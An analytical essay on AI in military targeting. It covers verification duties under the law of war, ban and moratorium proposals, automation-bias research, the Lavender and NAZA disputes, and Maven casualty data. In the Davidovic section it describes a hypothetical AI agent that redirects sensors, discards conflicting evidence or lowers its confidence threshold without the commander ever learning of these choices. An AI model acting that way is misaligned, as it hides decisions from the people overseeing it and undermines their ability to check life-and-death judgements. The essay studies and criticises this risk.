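If software can be too unreliable to use lawfully, someone has to be able to tell how reliable it is. No confidence threshold for battlefield use is public, so outsiders can't apply Rosenzweig and Pacholska's test. Even with a threshold, they would need an error rate measured on images like those the army uses. Armies have some reason for secrecy, since an enemy could use the details to avoid recognition, but they could still show the results to a parliamentary committee or an independent examiner.

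The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target raises a different problem. Suppose a drone matches a man in a courtyard to a wanted commander, and the combined intelligence makes it 80 per cent likely that the match is right. The drone can stay for 40 minutes, and a second aircraft could check within ten minutes whether the commander's phone is there. No treaty sets a minimum percentage, but an officer who fires at once has skipped a feasible check.

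If the man is getting into a car and may disappear, waiting may not be feasible. The officer would still have to decide whether 80 per cent is enough, and the law requires him to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. Rosenzweig and Pacholska accept that he may have to cancel the attack when the threat isn't immediate and another chance is likely. He can't decide any of this just by checking that the score is above the software's threshold, because the threshold is the same whether he has 40 minutes or one.

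Officials present speed as an advantage, but speed also affects how much checking is feasible. If software prepares a file in one minute instead of an hour, the staff have 59 more minutes to look for mistakes. A commander under attack may need that time to fire back, but one working through a list of people asleep at home has a much weaker excuse for spending it on more targets. It is harder to say whether a shortage of analysts excuses a hasty check when the army itself chose how many targets to pursue. The treaty doesn't define "feasible", and Rosenzweig and Pacholska note that there is very little case law on mistaken attacks.

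They also point out that the Pentagon has long been sceptical of the word "everything". Its revised manual on the law of war refers instead to "taking feasible precautions". An American commander could therefore admit that one more check was possible and still argue that he had done what the law required.

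## The case for banning or tightly limiting AI in targeting

Critics of AI in targeting share most of their reasons, but some want armies to stop using it and others would allow it under conditions. These positions are easy to confuse, partly because some organisations have supported more than one of them.

### A halt, a moratorium or conditions

*Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which the digital rights group Access Now issued with Amnesty International and others on 15 June 2026, makes the broadest demand. The signatories call on states to stop using AI tools in military targeting and to disclose how they now use AI in hostilities. They also want companies to stop selling decision-support systems for kill chains, including target-generating software and remote biometric surveillance, which would presumably cover matching faces from a drone. Access Now's press release gives the number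 of signatories as more than 200 "organizations and individuals". The list names 137 organisations and 165 individuals, dozens of whom work for Google.

The demand about kill chains may not be permanent, since the signatories say that meaningful human control isn't possible "at present". But they specify an end point only for software with non-lethal purposes, which they want companies to keep out of military decision-making until human control and accountability become possible.

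Human Rights Watch asked governments the same month for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". This is stricter than allowing AI under conditions, because such use would stop until the conditions were met. Among other things, the systems would have to be predictable and explainable, work at a speed people can follow, and use no data gathered by violating human rights. A tool that scores people using mass surveillance would fail the data condition even if it were accurate. Large neural networks may never be fully explainable, so the moratorium could last a very long time.

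In Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot also propose a halt until international rules exist. They say those rules should prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions and let people keep their personal data out of these systems. An army seems unlikely to honour a request to be left out from the population it is fighting, though a court might enforce one against a technology company. Article 36, a British organisation, also signed the joint statement, as did the campaign Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign and supports its call for a moratorium.

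The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the opposite assumption, that commanders may use these tools if they use them properly. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes 16 preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems. Under these, armies should first ask whether a task is suitable for AI at all, use a system only for tasks and settings in which they have rigorously tested it, and never base a legal assessment solely on its output. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council on 24 November 2026 that it did not seek to end all military uses of AI but wanted clear international rules, according to the Arabic-language news site Elbalad.

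Both organisations treat autonomous weapons separately and more strictly. The ICRC wants to prohibit any that target people, though PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) notes that the ICRC's joint appeal with the UN does not call for a blanket ban.

Suppose software flags a warehouse as a probable weapons store. If states had accepted the joint statement, the army's targeting cell wouldn't have the software. Under the ICRC's recommendations, an analyst could follow up the flag but would have to compare it with all the other intelligence reasonably available.

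The moratorium's scope depends on what "the basis" means. If it means the only basis, the moratorium would forbid nothing that the Israeli military says it does, because the military's rules already prohibit relying on the Gospel or Lavender alone. If it means any part of the basis, the moratorium would differ little from the joint statement while it lasts. Human Rights Watch worries a great deal about people deferring to software, which suggests the broader meaning.

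### The argument they share

Supporters of a ban or tight limits first argue that a rating like Lavender's describes everyone with a similar pattern of calls and movements, while the law requires a judgement about one particular man. Human Rights Watch argues that an operator who can't see how unreliable an inference is ends up applying the law to a picture of the situation that he can't test.

Evidence can test part of this argument. Researchers with access could compare ratings with what later turned out to be true, and find out whether analysts looked at anything else. The other part is a moral claim that a statistic about similar people is the wrong kind of reason to kill someone, even if it is accurate.

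If 90 of the 100 men in a compound are fighters, a man who walks out is 90 per cent likely to be one. A witness's account might make it equally likely that a particular man fired a rocket. Many people would find the witness's account a better reason to attack, because she would probably have said something else if he were innocent, whereas the figure for the compound would be the same whoever walked out.

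This objection may also rule out shooting at people for wearing an enemy uniform, which soldiers have long done and which also relies on evidence of belonging to a group. But an army adopts a uniform partly to mark its members, and a civilian can avoid wearing one, while he can't avoid having a brother who fights.

Critics also object to the speed and volume of AI-assisted targeting. In Estonia in 2025, British forces tested a targeting system called ASGARD that was meant to cut the process from hours or days to minutes. According to Human Rights Watch, they deployed the prototype about four months after the contract. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* claims that people can't verify enough targets to carry out 1,000 strikes a day. That depends partly on staffing, because 20 analysts working a ten-hour day would have 12 minutes per target, while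 200 would have two hours. An army's records could show how long its staff actually spent on each target.

Human Rights Watch argues that if an army chooses an AI-enabled method and pursues more targets than its staff have time to verify, it can't use the lack of time as a legal excuse.

Critics also argue that if hurried checks become normal, armies will gradually accept a lower standard of protection for civilians. *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (The Progressive, 2026), written by a campaigner, cites a Washington Post investigation into Israel's rules in Gaza. According to the investigation, the army normally required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a target but reduced this to one at the start of the war. At times, staff only had to confirm that the target was male.

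If the investigation is right, the standard clearly fell, but this is weak evidence that AI lowered it. Commanders changed the rule, and they might have done so after October 7 without any software. Jessica Dorsey's *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* traces the "quantification logics" of targeting back to the Vietnam War, so AI may be strengthening a much older habit. A better test would compare a military's rules before and after it adopted the tools, preferably during a period without other drastic changes.

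The last step concerns responsibility. Responsible Statecraft cites the law professor Laurie Blank, who uses "temporal accountability collapse" to describe mistakes that enter a system during training, years before anyone dies. An engineer, an analyst and a commander may each have contributed to a strike. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that armies often use AI systems to "launder accountability".

Critics and officials both accept the moral claim that somebody should answer for a bad strike. Whether investigators can trace the strike to particular decisions is a separate question of fact. Khlaaf holds the people who design and deploy the systems responsible, and the signatories of the joint statement want criminal liability for anyone who deploys AI that is then used to commit international crimes. These critics object that people who share the blame can easily pass it to one another or to the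 machine.

Part of the case does not depend on the factual claims. Spoljaric told the Security Council that human judgement remains necessary for every attack, even if the systems could apply the law of war precisely. The signatories of the joint statement also say that their concerns go beyond errors. If good evidence showed that AI reduced civilian deaths, anyone who still wanted to ban it would have to accept additional deaths for the sake of human judgement, which would be hard to defend to the families of the dead.

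For now, the critics mostly dispute that AI has any such benefit. Moyes and Guyot argue that "imagined benefits" shouldn't outweigh the harm people have experienced in real wars. Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026) reports that Spoljaric has also rejected the claim that new weapons are more humane and precise, citing the indiscriminate destruction in wars fought with the latest technology. But that destruction doesn't show what the same armies would have done without the technology.

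### Khlaaf's engineering objection

Khlaaf worked as a safety engineer in nuclear defence and aviation before she joined OpenAI. She says engineers in safety-critical work ask whether a system is accurate, reliable and fit for its purpose, so that its decisions don't harm anyone. She accuses AI companies of replacing these questions with others, such as whether their models are autonomous or conscious.

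She objects to military use because language models make things up even in ordinary conversation, when the user has time to check and often knows the subject. She says AI fails in situations unlike those in its training, and she considers such situations more likely in war than in cyberattacks. She sees no reason to trust a system with targets if it isn't dependable in easier conditions.

Reliability is also difficult to prove in war. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool makes mistakes in fewer than one case in 100, testers need about 300 cases in a row without a mistake, because a tool that errs in one case in 100 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. These cases must resemble the ones the tool will meet in use. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose its value once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Test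 data has the same problem. An army could collect 300 new cases, but if it tested the tool by acting on its suggestions, mistakes could kill people. Human Rights Watch complains that the battlefield has already become a testing ground.

Human Rights Watch also objects on legal grounds. It argues that an attacker who can't anticipate how a system will behave lacks the information the law requires, whether or not the attack harms any civilians. On this view, an unknown error rate can be worse than a high but known one, because staff who don't know how often a detector is wrong can't tell how much checking is enough. If they know it is wrong four times in ten, they can insist on a second source.

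Khlaaf's objection is very strong against acting on the software's output without a proper check, but less convincing against uses where mistakes are easy to catch. Software that searches 200 reports for mentions of children could be wrong half the time and still be useful, as long as an analyst reads what it finds and doesn't assume it found everything. Khlaaf would probably answer that people under pressure stop reading carefully. But the relevant comparison is with people doing the same task under the same pressure without the software, and she gives no figure for them.

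In a Public Citizen poll cited by The Progressive, three-quarters of respondents thought AI wasn't reliable enough to trust with life-or-death military decisions. The poll shows widespread distrust, but it doesn't measure how reliable the systems are. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), published on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, argues that protecting civilian infrastructure depends less on how well the technology performs than on legal discipline, transparency and human judgement. If so, a more accurate model would do little good in an army that uses it carelessly.

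### What a ban would leave in place

If armies gave up AI, they would still choose targets by slower, older methods, which also have a bad record. In the US campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, some attacks were "signature strikes", based on patterns of behaviour instead of a confirmed identity. According to Responsible Statecraft, these sometimes targeted people for being military-aged males living in a particular town. The magazine warns that AI trained on those campaigns could repeat the mistakes that people made in them.

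A ban could also remove software that protects civilians. The ICRC suggests that AI could gather public information about where civilians are, recognise protective emblems and help staff choose a weapon that causes less incidental harm. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. The joint statement calls for a halt to AI "in the conduct of military targeting" and makes no exception for these uses.

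The campaigners' best answer may be that working slowly protects people too. Suppose staff working by hand find 100 targets in a month and get 20 wrong, while staff using AI find 1,000 and get 100 wrong. With AI, the error rate is half as high, but there are five times as many mistakes. Moyes and Guyot describe the pattern so far as a growing volume of attacks "with scant human evaluation". The comparison depends on what the army would do without the extra targets. It might carry out fewer strikes, or it might bomb whole neighbourhoods because it didn't know which buildings mattered.

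A ban would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but software that finds trucks for a target list may be almost identical to software that finds them for a supply convoy. It is easier to check whether companies meet demands, because employees may notice what their employer sells. The Progressive describes how Microsoft workers and the campaign group MPower Change pressured the company into ending a contract with an Israeli intelligence unit that surveilled Palestinians. But armies can often find another supplier, as the Pentagon did after its dispute with Anthropic.

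### Conditions without inspection

Armies could accept many of the ICRC's conditions without changing what they do. The Israeli military says people already verify every target. The Pentagon's 2020 ethics principles include traceability and human judgement, but Responsible Statecraft objects that they don't cover what happens when these conflict with speed. An analyst who glances at a second source for five seconds can record that he cross-checked the target. When governments met in Spain in February 2026 to discuss responsible military AI, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that the "unenforceable guidelines" they were likely to produce weren't enough.

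Some of the ICRC's recommendations would be easier to check than others. The ICRC asks armies to preserve "tactical patience", which may mean deliberately slowing parts of the process so people have time to think. An army could set a minimum review time, and an inspector could check the system's logs to see whether analysts met it. It would be much harder to tell whether an analyst who kept a file open for ten minutes had thought about it. The ICRC also wants reviews after operations to examine how people responded to the software's suggestions. If the logs showed that analysts had accepted 995 out of 1,000 suggestions, an inspector would at least know to ask why. Another recommendation is a procedure for suspending a system until its developers have fixed and retested it.

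Responsible Statecraft proposes independent investigations with binding access, modelled on the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. Aviation is an appealing model, but armies may be less willing to cooperate than airlines, which usually want to know why a plane crashed and can't easily hide the crash. An army may prefer not to know why it hit the wrong house, and it can refuse access by arguing that the enemy would learn how its systems work.

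Conditions can still help in an army that wants to obey the law. If a lawyer notices that nobody has retested a detector since the fighting moved from the desert into a city, a written rule gives her grounds to object to using the detector. An army that ignores such rules would probably ignore a ban too.

The moratorium would shift the burden of proof to armies, which would have to show that their systems met the conditions before using them. Now, outsiders usually have to show after a strike that something went wrong. The ICRC also calls for testing and legal review before use, but it would have developers do the testing and states review their own systems.

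## Whether human approval of an AI-suggested target is a real decision

The American and Israeli militaries defend their targeting software by pointing to the person who approves each strike, and many of the proposed limits on the software also depend on that person. But a logged approval proves only that somebody pressed a button. It counts as a decision only if the reviewer could have noticed a mistake and stopped the strike.

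Human approval of an AI-suggested target is a real decision only if the reviewer has at least four things. She needs time, and she needs the evidence behind the suggestion, such as the drone video or the intercepted call, since a rating of 83 gives her nothing to examine. To be able to doubt the software, she has to know when it tends to go wrong as well as what a launcher looks like. She must also be free to refuse. If her superiors are shouting for more targets, as one Israeli officer described, she may get into more trouble for rejecting a good target than for approving a bad one.

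All four are necessary. An expert with an hour can't check a rating without seeing the calls behind it, and a complete file is little use to someone with ten seconds to read it.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have mostly studied people's ability to doubt what software tells them. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were writing about automation bias in the 1990s, and researchers now divide the mistakes it causes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software raised no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows the software's advice although it is wrong.

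A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more of these mistakes with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This could cancel part of the benefit of a more accurate tool. Suppose a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and analysts catch half its errors, so 5 per cent of its suggestions are errors that get through. A better tool is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, but analysts have learned to trust it and catch just one error in ten, so 3.6 per cent get through. The tool makes 60 per cent fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 28 per cent.

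People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The researchers ran their own experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. Horowitz and Kahn had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. For a fair comparison, the researchers used only the 702 of those adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

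Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary by checking the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In the five easier rounds, they could still see enough to work out the answer.

After most rounds, participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right. They also varied whether participants read that its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

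| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share misled when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful, because the row above it includes rounds in which the advice was right and couldn't have misled anyone. The last row's figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The margins of error are wide (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public), but they don't overlap.

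The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they had read that the source was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when they had read that it wasn't. Whether the source was a person or an algorithm made little difference. Kahn and colleagues consider this well-calibrated trust, which is reasonable if such descriptions are true. In the experiment, however, the "well tested" source was wrong just as often as the other one, so the cadets were trusting the description. In a real army, that description might come from the company that sold the software.

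The researchers think West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but admit they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and they volunteered for a small amount of course credit. Members of the public also scored barely better than guessing in practice, so many of them had little reason to stick with their first answer. Adjusting for practice scores partly corrects for this.

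The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is doubtful. The public sample should have produced about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent). The paper's analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, although the text describes excluding them. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer were counted as rejecting correct advice.

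The experiment is decent evidence that future officers don't automatically do what a computer suggests. But it tested only errors of commission, and no participant was exhausted, under orders or deciding whether someone would die. Participants could also check the computer's suggestion against what they saw of the aircraft, such as its tail shape, while an analyst who has only a Lavender rating has nothing to check it against.

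### Twenty seconds per target

One Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that they personally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person Lavender had marked was male. The officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp". A few seconds can be enough to check something simple when the evidence is on the screen, but it is much harder to determine whether a man belongs to an armed group.

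Checking that the target is male can catch some mistakes. If Lavender is wrong about 10 people in 100, and 3 of those are women who were using a fighter's phone, the check leaves 7 mistakes among 97 people, which lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to about 7. But the check can't catch a mistake when the person is a man, such as a fighter's brother, a rescue worker or someone with the same name as a fighter.

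By this account, the officer lacked both time and evidence, because the army didn't require anyone to examine the raw intelligence behind a rating. More training in how Lavender worked would have helped little. Yossi Sariel's 2021 book described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. An army that sees approval as a bottleneck has a reason to shorten it, but the book doesn't prove that this is why reviews were so short.

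Kahn and colleagues argue in a footnote that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. This explains who set the standard better than how long anyone looked at a file. If commanders had decided that Lavender's ratings were good enough, an officer could spend 20 seconds on a target without breaking any rule. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own habit early in the war, so it can't serve as an average for the whole army.

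### The soldiers in *NAZA* and their critics

Yuval Abraham, who wrote the +972 Magazine article, later made the documentary *NAZA* with Rachel Szor. The film, named after a Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, premiered at the Venice Film Festival in September 2026. It features 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers, most of them from intelligence.

According to Mesazhi's *Dokumentari për Gazën, “NAZA” transmetohet falas në mbarë botën më 7 dhjetor*, an Albanian-language report, the directors secretly recorded the interviews at night on Tel Aviv rooftops over three years. They say they spoke to more than 100 people with knowledge of the military's systems. The film also draws on Abraham's earlier investigations, so some of its testimony may repeat what the six officers told +972 Magazine rather than independently confirm it.

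*NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave*, a critical analysis in the Times of Israel, describes the film's new claims. One interviewee puts Lavender's margin of error at 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in Abraham's earlier article. The same interviewee says the system linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members and "certainly" recommended targeting thousands of people who didn't belong to the group. Another describes a night of strikes on the homes of several Hamas company commanders that killed their families but not the commanders, who were out fighting. If this is accurate, the reviewers had identified the right men but had not established that they were at home.

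The Times of Israel objects that the film offers no independent verification and gives no dates or places for the incidents. The film also leaves out most speakers' roles, so viewers can't tell who had first-hand knowledge. The newspaper found mistakes in the subtitles too. One man said there was "an approval of, like, 500 for a single person", which the subtitles made more definite by saying there was once approval "to kill 500 for one human target".

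The filmmakers also didn't give the army a chance to respond before the film came out. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *In its first detailed response to 'NAZA' documentary, IDF claims ‘fundamental errors’* (2026) reports that the army asked for a copy, didn't get one, and sent a representative to a screening in Bologna. It published a ten-page reply on 1 October. Jewish News' *IDF accuses ‘NAZA’ Gaza documentary of ‘distorting facts’ over civilian deaths* notes that the army based this reply on the representative's notes and public material, so it also had incomplete information.

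The army's main objection, quoted in Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, is that the witnesses usually described "only limited, initial stages dealing with intelligence" and not the much broader process of planning and approving strikes. The army also disputes the film's claim that officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior operative and 200 to kill a senior commander. It says the film mistook thresholds for permission to kill, and that above a threshold a more senior commander had to decide and could refuse. It adds that the real thresholds were much lower, but doesn't disclose them.

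The Jewish Chronicle's opinion piece *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* accuses the film of treating early intelligence assessments as final decisions. It also quotes The Guardian, which produced the film, as rejecting in reply the idea that all the participants were "junior-ranking officers involved only in the early stages of the targeting process". The newspaper said they included people involved in intelligence, operations and final authorisation. The filmmakers say they verified the sources' identities and the cases the sources described, and that Guardian editors had access to the underlying material.

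This partly answers the complaint about verification, because editors can check details that would expose a source if published. But outsiders can't repeat the check, and it doesn't make up for failing to ask the army. The Jewish Chronicle also fairly asks whether the interviewees who knew about final decisions were the ones who made the most serious claims, and the Guardian's answer doesn't settle that. The Guardian set 7 December 2026 for the film's free online release, according to ABC Audio's *'NAZA' sets global streaming release for free on 'The Guardian'* (2026), which should at least let many more Hebrew speakers compare the testimony with the subtitles.

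The distinction between early and late stages helps the army less when the mistake is about the target's identity. A commander might spend an hour on the choice of bomb and the number of civilians nearby while relying on intelligence officers to identify the target. If an intelligence officer had confirmed the wrong man in 20 seconds, the commander's hour of review would not catch the mistake. The army could answer this by showing that someone re-examined the evidence of identity at a later stage.

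### What a thousand strikes a day implies

A fast campaign doesn't prove that nobody had time to review the targets. Press reports claim that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which would mean one every 86 seconds on average. That is the time between strikes, and each review could have taken much longer, just as a factory can finish a car every minute even though each car takes a day to build.

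A thousand targets a day can be reviewed slowly or quickly, depending on the number of reviewers. The number of reviews in progress at once equals the number of targets per hour multiplied by the hours per review. A thousand targets a day is about 42 an hour, so if each review takes two hours, about 83 must be in progress at any moment, which would take roughly 250 reviewers in three shifts. At 20 seconds per review, one person could get through all 1,000 in under six hours.

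Reviews could also have started long before the war. If staff had already prepared 800 of the 1,000 targets, only 200 would have needed a full review that day. Ten teams working in parallel around the clock could have spent 72 minutes on each. The other 800 would still have needed a fresh check because buildings change use, which is one reason the strike on the school in Minab matters here. At ten minutes each, those checks would have added about 133 hours of work.

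The people with authority to approve a strike may have the least time, since an army can't add commanders as easily as analysts. If only four commanders had that authority and each worked 12 hours, they would have less than three minutes per target. They could approve targets in batches, but then they would give each one even less thought, unless someone else had already checked them.

The pace of strikes would be better evidence of the quality of review if the Pentagon also disclosed how many people reviewed the targets and how many targets it had prepared in advance.

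### When software chooses the evidence

More time doesn't help a reviewer much if the important evidence never reaches her. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that AI agents can displace human judgement before a file reaches the person who approves it. In the paper, an agent is a language model connected to a memory and to tools such as databases and sensors. It breaks a goal into steps, carries them out, assesses the results and repeats until its output indicates that it has met the goal.

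One of her examples is a commander who thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks the agent which one. The agent searches the available video, finds that three cameras recorded a little blue, matching the hostage's clothing, and reports the most likely truck. Before reporting, an agent could redirect a drone or discard a conflicting reading. It could also accept a lower level of confidence than usual because its memory includes a case where shade changed a vehicle's colour. The commander may never learn about these choices.

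Davidovic's fairly modest standard is that a person's judgement should form part of any ordinary explanation of why the army hit this target and not another. Much of that explanation usually lies in the intelligence. If software gathered and interpreted it, she argues, a person's final approval explains very little about the choice of target.

She compares the person who approves the strike to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video proving that the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor signs the papers charging an innocent man, but the mistake happened earlier, when the officer chose what to show her.

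Davidovic argues that even if people test an agent before use, it can alter its plan and draw on new memories during an operation, so the intentions of its developers and commanders may no longer explain the result. She also does not think people could supervise it as it works, because there is too much for them to follow. They would need another AI system to supervise it, and that system would also have to interpret the evidence.

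Davidovic's argument is strong against treating a final signature as sufficient, but human staff also select evidence for commanders. An analyst who turns 200 reports into one page leaves out nearly everything. If selection alone removed the commander's judgement, commanders would have lost it long before AI. Davidovic could respond that when an analyst selects the evidence, somebody's judgement still explains the strike, and the commander can ask the analyst why she left out a report. This is a good reply, but it means that the whole staff's work has to count as human judgement, not only the approval.

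The prosecutor in the example could have caught the mistake if she had been able to search the police file and had thought to look for an alibi. As a partial remedy, an army could give analysts access to the raw records and require agents to list the evidence against their conclusions. This would help only if the list was reasonably complete or the analysts had time to search for what was missing.

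Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents. She finds no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, has a language model at its core. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

She considers a ban unrealistic and instead proposes better testing, safeguards that no language model has to interpret, and limits on how far human judgement can be from the outcome. She accepts that human involvement can reduce the risks of object-recognition software. This fits the West Point results, since the cadets could compare the advice with the picture.

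### Trained intuition as a check

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, are more hopeful about people who use software without being able to see how it reaches its answers. They argue that with enough experience, an operator can sense when a system is near its limits, much as an animal handler learns from subtle cues what an animal is likely to do.

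They also think people notice things nobody told them to look for. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, which could make a person hesitate to kill him even if the law allows it. In another of their examples, software flags an unarmed man as a threat, and the person reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon and corrects the mistake.

Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress can use up. They say a commander should use an opaque system only if she expects that handling everything herself would leave her unable to make later decisions responsibly. If judgement were measured from 0 to 100, a commander who delegated tasks should finish the day close to 0, because having plenty left would mean she delegated too much.

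This would discourage commanders from using AI just because it is convenient. But a commander who has almost no judgement left would also struggle to question a surprising suggestion that arrives late in the day. It would be safer to keep some in reserve, even if that meant delegating a little more or attacking fewer targets.

The two philosophers accept that automation bias, tiredness and limited technical knowledge can undermine good judgement. They say superiors should take the decision away from people who can't recognise their own limits. They treat trained judgement as one layer of protection alongside technical safeguards and rules.

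They offer no experiment to show that military operators develop this intuition, and it may be hard to develop in targeting. An animal handler soon finds out whether she has read the animal correctly, but an analyst who approves a strike on a house may never learn who was inside. Years of experience could therefore make the analyst more confident without making her more accurate. An army could supply some of the missing feedback by training analysts on old cases with known answers, including wrong suggestions from the software, and telling them afterwards which mistakes they had missed.

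Even very good intuition depends on what the reviewer can see. The reviewer in the example caught the mistake because the video showed an unarmed man. If an agent had passed on only a written summary describing an armed man, the reviewer might have had no reason to doubt it.

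## Whether AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian deaths

Supporters of AI in targeting often say that it protects civilians. This can mean that the average strike kills fewer of them, or that fewer die in the war as a whole. The difference depends on the number of strikes:

total civilian deaths = number of strikes × average deaths per strike

Targeting software can reduce civilian deaths per strike and still increase total civilian deaths if it also helps an army carry out more strikes. Suppose an army kills 40 civilians in 100 strikes, an average of 0.4 per strike. If software halves that average but helps the army carry out 500 strikes, the army will kill 100 civilians. When deaths per strike halve, the total still rises if the number of strikes more than doubles.

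A higher total of civilian deaths could still be the lesser evil if the extra strikes ended the war sooner, but that claim would need its own evidence.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which The Intercept published with Airwars in November, is the main attempt to test with casualty data whether AI-assisted targeting reduces civilian deaths. He studied Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase that US special forces were using. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided remains classified, so he compared all alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

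| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Total deaths and deaths per strike both rose. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the higher toll per strike.

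The change per strike is less certain than the change in the total. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had been the same in both periods, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time.

Shabibi acknowledges that much else changed in Somalia. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased deaths without AI.

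The timing also suggests that Maven didn't start the increase in strikes. Amnesty International counted 14 in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, according to the Mail & Guardian. The biggest jump came in 2017, which was nearly over when Maven arrived. The special operators in Somalia also disconnected the software at first, so some of the strikes after its arrival were presumably carried out without it.

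A different baseline reverses the result per strike. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites earlier Airwars totals of at least 134 civilian deaths in 276 strikes and ground operations during Trump's first term, compared with at least 59 in 67 under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. By that count, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. This comparison is no better as evidence about AI, since Trump's term began before Maven arrived and the records may omit earlier strikes that harmed no civilians.

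The same comparison in Iraq and Syria would probably make Maven look better than it should. Maven also arrived there in December 2017, after the battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended. Civilian deaths would have fallen when the urban fighting stopped, whatever software the Americans used.

The Somali figures can't show whether Maven caused or prevented any deaths. The toll might have risen further without it, and Shabibi considers it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in a large enough sample of cases. But the figures do count against any claim that civilians in Somalia became safer overall once the US military had AI.

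### The van at Barisha

Shabibi's article opens with the US special forces raid of 26 October 2019 on the hideout of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Barakat Ahmad Barakat and two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving home from their work at an olive press. Shabibi writes that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed both cousins and blew off Barakat's right hand. Shabibi's source for Maven's role is Katrina Manson's book.

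The US military denied harming civilians. It said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots, and US Central Command called its use of force "appropriate, necessary and proportionately scaled", according to NPR.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) examined a redacted copy of the military's 2020 report. Troops saw the van at 11:26 p.m. and watched it drive 165 metres towards the compound. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road about 15 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot believed explosions after the strike came from weapons in the van, but investigators couldn't establish what had exploded. They apparently never contacted Barakat. The Pentagon later reopened the case, but Shabibi writes that it never released the results.

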